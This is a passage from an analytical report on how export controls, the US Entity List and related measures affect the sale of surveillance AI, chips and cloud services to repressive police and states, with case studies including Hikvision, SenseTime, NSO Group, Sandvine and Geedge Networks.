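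The requirement also depends on where the customer is based. Egypt is not in Country Group D:5, so its police could rent any number of H200s in a foreign data centre without triggering the requirement, while a Chinese biotechnology company searching for new drugs could trigger it.

BIS could lower the limit to a TPP of 200,000, just low enough to cover the city's system. But two ordinary servers, each with eight H200s, have a combined TPP of about 253,000. Any Chinese hospital, university or start-up that wanted to rent two such servers abroad would have to use a data centre with a licence, and the police could switch to weaker chips.

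### Checking who the customer is

Suppliers can comply with the rule only if they know who is using their computers. BIS requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether companies in the countries concerned own them directly or indirectly. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) had already required buyers of H200 chips in China to screen their remote users with "Know Your Customer" procedures, similar to banks' identity checks.

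Some suppliers have gone further than the law requires. Before BIS published the November rule, Nvidia was reportedly telling data-centre customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule came out, the company warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

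The caution soon spread to other customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects. These accounts are second-hand and only weeks old, so it is too early to say how long the disruption will last. A delivery freeze affects a Thai university as much as a data centre with Chinese tenants.

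Identity checks work best when the customer uses its own name. A provider that sees a contract with a city's Public Security Bureau knows it is dealing with the police. Landasoft, whose software ran on the Xinjiang police platform, is a harder case. When it opened its Amazon and Microsoft accounts, a basic check would have shown an ordinary software company. To learn of its police work, the providers would have had to ask who its customers were or read its Chinese-language procurement contracts.

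A determined buyer can also have a shell company in Singapore open the account. The November rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a barred company, so this would still be illegal above the threshold if the provider knew the account was for such a company. Below the threshold, the provider has no duty under this rule to find out who is behind the account.

### What engineers contribute

Police who own their chips and programs may still need help to make them useful. In the running example, the cameras capture 100,000 faces a second. If the police have a watchlist of 1,000 people, the software makes 100 million comparisons a second. A program that wrongly matches one pair in a million would send officers 100 false alerts every second. To reduce that to one a minute, the program could wrongly match only one pair in six billion.

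An experienced engineer can reduce the number of false matches by discarding blurred faces, raising the score that counts as a match and requiring the same match in several frames. Without that work, the system would produce too many false matches to be usable, even for police who care little about arresting the wrong person. Once the system works, the police no longer need the engineer every day, so a control on customisation has most effect before the system goes live.

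Ordinary export controls cover the engineer's work only if it involves sending controlled software or technology abroad. American law can also regulate the person, and BIS has long applied this power to Americans who help with foreign weapons programmes. Congress extended it to cover work for military intelligence services in 2018 and for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services" in December 2022.

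BIS proposed to use the newest part of this power in July 2024, in the same Federal Register notice as the face recognition controls. The proposal would have required Americans to get a licence before giving "support" to security agencies that BIS identified on the Entity List. Under the existing weapons rules, support includes servicing equipment and doing any contract or job that the person knows may help the barred user. An American who tuned Chinese-made software for a listed police force could have needed a licence, even though the software was outside American jurisdiction.

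This would also have addressed the hosting problem. An American company that matched faces for a listed force on a server in Virginia would have been providing a service to that force, whether or not anything counted as an export. The definition of a security agency was broad enough to include private prisons, forensic laboratories and data centres that did police work under contract.

The proposal had two weaknesses. First, support for an unlisted agency would have remained legal, so BIS would have had to list the right police forces and update the list as they reorganised. Second, a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is generally not a "US person", so a company might have avoided the rule by giving the contract to its Singapore subsidiary and keeping American staff off the project. Still, this was the most direct control on services that support repression that BIS had drafted.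 BIS has not adopted it, though Congress has already supplied the legal authority.

The EU also regulates technical assistance, but its rules do little to curb repressive uses. Its Dual-Use Regulation defines the term broadly, to include repairs, maintenance, training and advice, even by telephone. But Article 8 requires a licence only for assistance with items on the EU's control list that are intended for one of the weapons-related or military purposes in the EU's three older catch-all controls.

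Repression is not one of the purposes for which Article 8 requires a licence. If a European company sold a covert surveillance system, it might have to seek a licence under Article 5, but an engineer who later advised the police on using it would not need one under Article 8. A software update might count as a new export under Article 5. Member states can extend the assistance rules to unlisted items, and since 2015 Germany has required licences for technical assistance with certain communications surveillance systems. The simplest European reform would be to add the purposes in Article 5 to Article 8.

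### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

The best-known case of a cloud provider stopping a surveillance customer involved no export control. In August 2025, The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Israeli military intelligence's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with much of the data in the Netherlands. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources in the company and Israeli intelligence.

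A few months before the August report, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said it found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. They examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services.

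On 25 September, about seven weeks after the report, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Its other contracts with the Israeli military continued, including work on cybersecurity. The unit had probably moved the recordings by then. The Guardian reported that they left the Netherlands within days of the August story, and its sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

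Microsoft could switch off the service quickly, but it investigated only after a leak. Its own monitoring had not uncovered the use, although its records contained enough to support much of the story. Because Microsoft acted alone, the customer could look for another American supplier. An export control that applied to every American provider would also have barred the customer from Amazon, but it would have required the US government to restrict the intelligence service of a close ally, which it showed no sign of wanting to do.

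### Cisco v. Doe

Until June 2026, companies that customised surveillance systems also risked being sued in the United States by victims. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sued Cisco over its part in the Golden Shield, the country's police technology programme. They alleged that Cisco had developed customised software in California and Chinese authorities had used it to identify, arrest and torture thousands of believers.

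The alleged customisation went well beyond selling routers to the police. According to the complaint, Cisco helped build a library of patterns typical of Falun Gong members' internet activity, alerts to officials when those patterns appeared, and software that recognised the movement's images. One plaintiff said interrogators poured ice water on him and brought up his emails and a website he had created anonymously. No court ever tried these claims, and Cisco has long denied them.

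A federal appeals court allowed the case to continue in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 June 2026 (Scheffer 2026, *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*). The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. Six justices limited it to the three offences its drafters had in mind: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. They also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not allow suits for aiding and abetting torture.

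The majority suggested that "the political branches or other international actors may well provide redress". Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision shut out virtually every future plaintiff with a claim under international law.

Scheffer, who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, believes the ruling gives companies an incentive to profit from abuses. It may change incentives less than Scheffer believes, because these suits rarely succeeded. Courts dismissed 248 of the about 300 filed by 2022. Plaintiffs can also still sue in state courts and abroad. But even a weak suit could cost a company years of legal fees and force it to disclose internal documents. Cisco spent 15 years defending itself in this case.

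The ruling makes export controls more important because federal courts will no longer examine most customisation after the fact. If a company breaks no export rule when it adapts a system to find members of a banned religion, there may be no other federal law to stop it. Such work often breaks no export rule now, because the proposal on Americans' support for security agencies is not in force. Adopting the proposal would let BIS block a project before anyone is arrested, which a lawsuit could not do, but it would not compensate people already harmed.

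### The cost of watching customers

A provider can check a customer's identity without learning what the customer does. It can also count the chips and hours the customer uses, which is all the November rule requires. To find out whether a customer is tracking dissidents, it might have to read the customer's files and requests, which would itself be surveillance.

Inspection would not always work, either. The city's cameras could turn each face into 512 numbers before sending anything to the cloud. At four bytes a number, sending 100,000 faces a second would take about 200 megabytes a second, which is manageable for a large city. The provider would see only lists of numbers, similar to those a phone maker or a bank might send. Customers can also encrypt stored data so that the provider cannot read it.

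The people most exposed by routine inspection would include those the policy is meant to protect. A human rights group may keep witness statements on the same cloud as a police contractor. If the provider scanned both customers' files, it would create copies or logs that a hacker could steal or a government could demand. Even an identity check could endanger an exiled journalist who uses a false name to hide from the police at home.

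Regulators could avoid much of this by checking customers rather than content. They could require police, security agencies and their contractors to declare what a system is for and accept a contract that allows suspension. Small private accounts would need no such declaration. When a credible complaint arrived, the provider would first examine its own business records, as Microsoft's lawyers did. Some abusive customers would escape detection, particularly those behind shell companies, but providers would not have to read every customer's files.

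Governments can also use service cut-offs against people who investigate abuses. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Later that year, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product.

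## What has the Entity List done to surveillance companies?

A government that cannot describe a surveillance product precisely can restrict the buyer instead. When BIS puts an organisation on its Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it almost anything subject to American export rules, at any layer of the AI stack. If BIS listed the police force in the running example, suppliers would need a licence to send it the 190 T4 cards, even though the cards fall below every chip threshold. They would also need one for an American face-matching program, the storage drives and the office printers.

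The force could still download an open-weight model, because the rules do not cover published weights, and it could probably use a program hosted on an American server.

The results have varied widely. The largest Chinese camera maker on the list has grown by more than half since BIS listed it in 2019, while Sandvine, a Canadian network company, left dozens of countries to get off the list.

### The 2019 listing and the human rights ground

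In October 2019, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) lists the region's Public Security Bureau, 18 of its local bureaus, the Xinjiang Police College and eight companies. The companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech recognition company iFlytek.

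A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. A majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. For the 28, BIS said it would refuse most licence applications by default and consider a few kinds of item, such as explosives detectors, case by case.

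The restriction also covers some foreign goods, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019) explains. A foreign product usually needs a licence if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. For example, a Taiwanese company selling Hikvision a $10,000 server would need a licence if the controlled American parts were worth $3,000, but not if they were worth $2,000, unless another rule applied.

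The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used the list in a surveillance case in 2011, when it added a company in the United Arab Emirates that had sent American internet-filtering devices to Syria. But the regulations did not mention human rights among the grounds for listing until March 2023. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) presents the change as confirming a long-standing position. A federal appeals court had already agreed in 2022, in a case brought by a listed Chinese textile company, that adding human rights violators "falls comfortably within" the agency's powers.

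By July 2024, BIS had listed 103 organisations on human rights grounds, but many of them had nothing to do with surveillance. A March 2023 rule, for example, added Nicaragua's national police and five suppliers of military equipment to Burma's armed forces. In December 2024, BIS listed eight more organisations for human rights reasons, including the Chinese camera maker Uniview, bringing the total to at least 111.

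The Bureau of Industry and Security has not published a newer count. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 142 additions to the Entity List in 2025, but its examples concern advanced computing, hypersonic weapons and Iranian drones.

The US made no additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and late June 2026, after averaging one round every 35 days from 2018 to 2024, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

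### Hikvision, SenseTime and iFlytek since 2019

The three companies' published accounts give these revenues, in billions of yuan:

| Company | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 49.8 | 57.7 | 81.4 | 92.5 |
| iFlytek | 7.9 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| SenseTime | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, written just after the listing, expected Hikvision to suffer more than software developers because its cameras and servers used specialised American parts, but noted that the company was already stockpiling. Hikvision's inventories roughly doubled in 2019, to about 11 billion yuan. Its revenue rose every year through 2024, but its profit peaked in 2021 and fell back to about its 2019 level by 2024.

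Hikvision's overseas business grew too, from about 28% of revenue in 2019 to roughly a third in 2024. An October 2026 ChinaTechNews article, *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant*, still described Hikvision as the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment.

SenseTime had also prepared. A board member told the journalist Hawkins that the company had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve" (*Banned, But Not Broken*, 2020). An analyst quoted in the same piece believed that some companies on the Entity List were buying American chips from unofficial resellers. Hawkins cites an outside estimate of about $750 million for SenseTime's 2019 revenue, which turned out to be far too high. The company's accounts show about $440 million, still a large increase on 2018.

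SenseTime has since changed its business. Its sales of city surveillance and management systems fell by nearly half in 2022. It launched a family of large language models in 2023, and by 2024 generative AI brought in almost two-thirds of its revenue.

iFlytek found a way to use American chips without buying them. In March 2023, the Financial Times reported, citing employees, that the company was renting time on Nvidia A100s it could not legally import. iFlytek released its own large language model that year. Much of its revenue comes from products for schools and consumers, so its growth says little about demand for surveillance.

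There is some evidence that the companies withdrew from Xinjiang. SenseTime sold its stake in one surveillance venture and left another that supplied police there, but did both before BIS listed it. Hikvision reportedly ended contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang in late 2024. Those contracts dated from 2017, so the authorities had probably received most of the equipment years earlier.

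### Separating the listing from everything else

The listing may have hurt the companies even though their revenue grew. They might have grown faster without it, and they may have paid more for parts or spent engineers' time redesigning products. But the timing of Hikvision's slowdown does not suggest that the listing was the company's main problem. Its revenue grew by 28% in 2021, two years after the listing, and by only 2% in 2022, when Chinese cities were in lockdown and local governments were short of money.

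If these companies lost American customers, it was mainly because of measures other than the Entity List. The list restricts what they can buy, not what they can sell, so Americans could still legally buy a Hikvision camera after October 2019. But a 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision equipment, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new Hikvision and Dahua models for the American market. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports that the commission later widened its import restrictions to older Huawei and ZTE equipment.

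The Entity List does not restrict investment either. Hawkins found that Fidelity, Qualcomm and other American shareholders still appeared to own stakes in SenseTime seven months after the listing. In December 2021, days before SenseTime was due to go public in Hong Kong, the Treasury banned Americans from buying its shares. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million that month. The Treasury's 2021 bans also covered Hikvision, but not iFlytek.

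Huawei's experience suggests that a listing's effect depends on its scope. BIS listed the company in May 2019, yet Huawei reported that its revenue grew by 18% that year. In 2020, BIS extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, although part of the fall came from selling its Honor phone brand. The October 2019 listing of the surveillance companies did not include this wider rule.

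### The subsidiary gap

An Entity List restriction applies only to the organisation that BIS names. Covington notes that it does not automatically extend to unlisted subsidiaries or other affiliates, although suppliers must take care that an affiliate is not a front for the listed company.

SenseTime benefited from the narrow scope of its listing. In 2020, BIS changed the listing from "Sense Time" to Beijing SenseTime, one of the group's subsidiaries. The parent company told investors in its share-sale prospectus that the listing had had no "material adverse impact" on its business, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). Its lawyers had concluded that only the Beijing subsidiary was restricted. That subsidiary was a major part of the group, owning 68 of the 100 patents the group considered most important. But a sister company in Shanghai could buy American chips that the Beijing company could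 not.

Hikvision had the opposite arrangement, with a listed parent and unlisted subsidiaries. Wang reports in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* that five of the companies BIS added in March 2023 were Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang. BIS listed them more than three years after it listed their parent.

In September 2025, BIS tried to deal with the problem through the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed organisations.

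| Company | Ownership | Restricted under the Affiliates Rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip buyer | Camera Co. owns 30% and Face Co. owns 20% | Yes, because the stakes add up to 50% |
| Chip buyer's subsidiary | The chip buyer owns 60% | Yes, because its owner is restricted |
| Software company | Camera Co. owns 49% | No, but suppliers should look more closely |
| Face Co.'s parent | It owns all of Face Co. | No, because no listed company owns it |
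| Face Co.'s sister company | The same parent owns both | No, for the same reason |

The rule would have covered Hikvision's majority-owned subsidiaries without BIS having to find and name each one. It would not have covered SenseTime's parent or sister companies, because Beijing SenseTime does not own them. BIS would have to list the parent again to cover them. A company could also escape the rule by selling a few shares, if it found a buyer not on the list.

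Koren and Spicher estimate that the rule newly restricted about 20,000 companies in China alone. China retaliated, and after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, the United States suspended the rule for a year, about six weeks after it took effect. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce.

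The rule was not limited to surveillance companies, and most of the 20,000 companies it affected presumably had no connection to repression. That breadth made the rule more disruptive to trade and a more obvious concession in negotiations. A narrower rule covering only subsidiaries of organisations listed on human rights grounds would have affected far fewer companies, although China might still have objected.

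### Licences and penalties

A listing does little if officials approve the sales anyway. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

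The report presents these figures as proof that the new administration was stricter than the old one. But the first figure covers four years and the second covers nine months, and the report omits the number of applications, which is needed to calculate a refusal rate. It also doesn't list surveillance companies separately. Huawei and SMIC received more than half of the earlier licences, so all the other listed companies together received about 1,000 at most.

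Congress should now get better information. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) describes a law requiring BIS to report each year on licence applications and end-use checks involving listed organisations. The reports go to congressional committees, so outside researchers may not see the details.

The annual report describes 53 administrative actions and the convictions of 65 people and companies in fiscal year 2025. Its case tables identify no surveillance company or police force as a buyer. Many of the cases involve guns sent to Mexico or the Caribbean, or aircraft parts for Russia. Several involve buyers on the Entity List. For example, BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence for selling chip design tools to a Chinese military university.

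The descriptions are brief, so the absence is not conclusive. One man's exports to unnamed "Chinese Listed Entities" included specialised imaging equipment, and a court sealed two other sentencings. BIS has penalised sales of surveillance equipment. In 2013, a Dubai distributor agreed to pay $2.8 million over American web-monitoring devices that ended up in Syria, but that case arose from the embargo on Syria, not the Entity List.

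The lack of cases may mean that suppliers are obeying the rules or selling legally to unlisted subsidiaries, or that BIS has given its few investigators other priorities. The published cases give American companies little reason to fear a penalty for selling to a listed surveillance firm, even though BIS can impose very large ones. In February 2026, it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million over exports to a listed company.

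### NSO Group, Intellexa and Sandvine

BIS has also listed companies outside China that sell to police and intelligence agencies. Three of them responded very differently.

| Company | Product | Listed | Change in conduct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Pegasus phone spyware | November 2021 | Limited | Still listed in early 2026, under American owners |
| Intellexa | Predator phone spyware | July 2023 | Little visible | Still listed in early 2026 |
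| Sandvine | Equipment that inspects and filters internet traffic | February 2024 | Left dozens of countries | Removed in October 2024 |

The listing damaged NSO Group, an Israeli company, within weeks. Its incoming chief executive resigned, and the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. Israel's defence ministry reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37, dropping Saudi Arabia and Morocco among others. That decision may have limited abuse more than the loss of American supplies did, because it took away customers. In 2022, the American defence company L3Harris dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected.

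NSO survived its listing and kept selling Pegasus. It also faced a lawsuit from WhatsApp, whose users it had helped governments hack, so the listing was not its only difficulty. At the trial in 2025, the company reported losses of $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. American investors took control of it later in 2025. The listing did not prevent this because the Entity List restricts exports to a company, not investment in it.

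Intellexa is a network of companies in several European countries, and BIS listed four of them. In 2024, the Treasury added financial sanctions against Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and several associates. Such sanctions are much stricter than a listing because they freeze assets and bar Americans from nearly all dealings with those named. Researchers saw activity from Predator, Intellexa's spyware, fall and then recover as its operators set up new servers. Amnesty International reported in December 2025 that Predator had been used against a human rights lawyer in Pakistan earlier that year. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa later that month.

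Sandvine is the Entity List's clearest success. BIS listed it for supplying technology that Egypt's government used to censor the web and target political opponents and human rights activists. Seven months later, Sandvine announced it would leave countries it did not consider democracies. It had already left 32 and was leaving another 24, and it promised to be out of Egypt by the end of March 2025. It also brought human rights experts into its management. BIS took it off the list in October 2024, and the company now trades as AppLogic Networks.

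Sandvine probably gave in to the pressure because it had more to lose. Most of its customers were ordinary telecoms operators that used its equipment to manage traffic, so it could drop the abusive governments and stay in business. Its lenders, who took over the company in 2024, also had good reason to want it off the list. Spyware companies sell almost entirely to governments, and NSO would have few customers left if it dropped every one that might misuse Pegasus.

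BIS also rewarded Sandvine by removing it from the Entity List within eight months. Chinese surveillance companies have less reason to expect removal. Hikvision's controlling shareholder is a state-owned military contractor, so Hikvision's managers could hardly promise the US government that they would stop serving the Chinese police. A listing can only limit such companies' supplies.

### The proposal to cover whole classes of police

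Adding organisations to the Entity List one at a time is slow. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name twice, and BIS had to amend the listing each time. Police forces rarely change their names to avoid sanctions, but they do reorganise, and there are thousands of them.

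BIS's July 2024 proposal on security agencies would have avoided this problem in embargoed countries. According to the Federal Register notice, exporters would have needed a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to any security body there, including national ministries, town police forces and labour camps, whether or not BIS had named that body.

The proposal excluded fire, ambulance and rescue services. Where one department combined these with policing, BIS would have judged each case separately to avoid holding up life-saving equipment. The proposal would also have let BIS apply the same requirement to particular security bodies in countries without an embargo, by adding them to the Entity List with a special footnote.

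The proposal would have covered fewer items than an ordinary listing does. Products in the residual EAR99 class, such as the Seagate hard drives in the Huawei case, would have stayed uncontrolled unless BIS had sent the exporter a specific notice. But many everyday servers and graphics cards are on the Commerce Control List, in its least restricted entries. If the city police were in an embargoed country, the proposal would probably have covered their T4s as well as the face-matching software that BIS wanted to add to the list.

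Because BIS has not adopted the proposal, American companies can still send many ordinary computing products to an unlisted police force without a licence, even in some countries under an arms embargo.

### Should governments control the buyer or the product?

Half of the commenters in BIS's 2020 inquiry preferred end-use and end-user controls, arguing that surveillance products have too many harmless uses for a list of controlled products to separate them from the harmful ones. Many of these commenters were exporters, who benefit commercially when restrictions cover only a few named buyers and leave the rest of the market open. The argument is still sound for chips, because one can tell almost nothing about a chip's purpose from the chip itself. It is weaker for a system built to match faces in a crowd against a police watchlist, because few harmless customers need one.

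End-user controls also fail when a shell company hides the buyer, because a supplier that suspects nothing never applies for a licence. A shell company can lie on a licence application for a listed product too, but the application gives officials a chance to check before the sale.

Adding a buyer such as Xinjiang's police to the Entity List also accuses its government of abuse. That is partly the point, but it gives the government a reason to retaliate. The United States stopped adding companies and suspended the Affiliates Rule when it wanted better relations with China. A licence requirement for face recognition systems that applied to most countries would not single out any government, so it might be easier to maintain through a trade dispute. It would also make a larger number of harmless customers wait for licences.

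The two kinds of control can work together. A government could require licences to export purpose-built surveillance systems to most countries, and to export ordinary computing equipment only when the buyer is a security agency with a record of abuse. An exporter would then need a licence to sell the city police either the matching system or the T4s, but could sell the same T4s to a hospital in that city without one.

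## Can barred buyers turn to other suppliers?

Even if an export control keeps all American technology from the city police, they may be able to buy a working face recognition system from a country that does not restrict it. Unlike diversion, this substitution is legal, so stricter enforcement would not stop it.

Barred buyers can turn to other suppliers quickly. The Canadian company Sandvine supplied the first version of Pakistan's national internet firewall, then pulled out of the country in 2023. By December of that year, the Chinese company Geedge Networks had a replacement running.

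### Who sells surveillance AI to autocracies?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) records 1,636 deals in the international trade in face recognition and related systems between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. The four economists started with 1,300 sources cited in a Carnegie Endowment report, 313 of which described an actual deal. They then searched company websites and news reports, adding companies from a financial database of about 2,900 surveillance AI firms. Software extracted the details of each deal, and a person checked them.

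The economists tested whether China sells more surveillance AI to undemocratic governments than its other exports would predict. They compared the deals with customs data on 16 categories of other advanced goods, adjusting for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller. They classed countries by Polity score, a standard measure of how democratic a government is.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, and this gap was about 22 percentage points wider than the gap for other advanced goods. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern.

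The averages for the 100 largest economies show how much of the trade involves neither country:

| Supplier | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

American companies made fewer than a tenth of the deals with less democratic countries, and Chinese companies made about a quarter. Many of the remaining sellers are probably in countries friendly to the United States. Germany, for example, was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. But these figures count deals regardless of size, so a contract for one bridge counts as much as one for a whole city.

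Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on what else the economists controlled for. They found no similar rise for mature democracies, for American surveillance AI or for other advanced Chinese goods.

### What the trade data can show about cause

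Beraja and colleagues think unrest probably led to the purchases, because imports did not rise in the years before the unrest. That is plausible, but the data are annual, so they cannot show whether the protests or the contract came first when both happened in the same year. A government planning a crackdown might also buy cameras and provoke protests at the same time. Imports of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern, which suggests that the cameras were often part of a wider effort to tighten control.

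The evidence that the technology keeps autocrats in power is weaker. Election quality also declined in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but the economists think the purchases and the decline both probably result from a government's move towards greater control. Of the 21 countries that bought an above-median amount in such periods, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

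None of this directly measures whether barred buyers switch suppliers. That would require following buyers before and after an export ban, and the data end before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. The closest test in the study concerns voluntary bans. Starting in 2018, Microsoft, IBM and Google, three of the 23 American companies in the data, announced limits on sales to police or governments. China was already selling disproportionately to autocracies before then, although the pattern was somewhat weaker. Its companies therefore did not need American firms to withdraw to win these customers, and a buyer that later lost an American supplier would have had established Chinese ones to turn to.

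### Alternatives at each layer in 2026

Barred buyers will find the most advanced chips hardest to replace. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit its main ways of expanding.

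Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers are nevertheless replacing Nvidia at home. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang has a commercial reason to blame the controls, but Beijing's own rules also contributed. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market.

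Huawei also wants foreign customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) names Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei is exploring and reports that the company's next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027. Chinese AI companies will compete for much of the supply, but a police force does not need many chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that implies Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. If they made 400,000, 1% of those chips could power the face recognition system from the running example in about 300 cities.

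The police could also buy a much more modest product, Huawei's Atlas 300I Pro, a card for running trained models. Huawei advertises it at 140 trillion 8-bit operations a second, slightly faster than the Nvidia T4. About 180 of these cards could therefore replace the 190 T4s, if someone adapted the police's software to run on them as efficiently.

The police may not need another supplier for models, since they can download open weights. Chip controls did not stop Chinese developers from producing good open-weight models. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's low-cost success to better memory management and synthetic training data.

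Chinese companies have offered complete policing systems for more than a decade. The trade data include a Huawei "Safe City" project in Laos from 2015. Buying the whole system from one company also spares the police from fitting separate parts together. A force that already has American equipment may find switching more expensive, because it has to either make the new software work with its old cameras and databases or replace them.

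Cloud customers can usually switch suppliers more easily than customers with their own equipment, but they need another provider to switch to. Tang and Tran warn that if governments define remote access differently, customers will move to non-American providers or to American providers' data centres abroad. They might also start buying chips again, legally or from smugglers, so a control on one layer can increase demand at another. A buyer that can get an H200 under licence, in turn, has less reason to rent one.

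### The Geedge leak

Geedge Networks sells governments a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Its founder, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall. In 2024, someone leaked more than 100,000 of the company's internal documents. Journalists, human rights groups and the Tor Project, which develops software for avoiding censorship, spent almost a year examining them, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

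The documents showed that Geedge had customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, as well as in Chinese regions including Xinjiang. Its system mainly inspects internet traffic and is not a face recognition product. But it is integration software built for state customers, so it is a good test of whether a government can replace a Western system of that kind.

In Pakistan, Geedge's equipment is installed at sites such as the stations where undersea cables come ashore. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) describes how operators can use it to block websites and the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get around censorship. They can also see who visited a site and from which phone and SIM card, read unencrypted email and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic.

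Tom's Hardware reports that the installation in Myanmar covered 26 data centres and monitored 81 million simultaneous connections. Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China's Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies* (2025) names 13 telecoms companies that were integral to the system and warns that the military junta can use it to track down and arrest civilians.

Pakistan installed its first firewall, the Web Monitoring System, in 2018. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traced the system's technology to Sandvine through trade records and earlier reporting. Sandvine left the country in 2023, months before the United States put it on the Entity List. A leaked status document dated 8 December 2023 shows a replacement system from Geedge at several sites, with 650,000 web addresses in its records.

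The replacement was not entirely Chinese:

| Component | Supplier | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and monitoring software | Geedge, China | Replaced Sandvine's system |
| Servers | H3C, China | Shipped by a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company |
| Some early filtering hardware | Sandvine, Canada | Reused from the first firewall |
| Equipment that taps fibre-optic cables | Niagara Networks, United States | Reused from the first firewall |
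| Licensing software | Thales, France | Built into Geedge's product |

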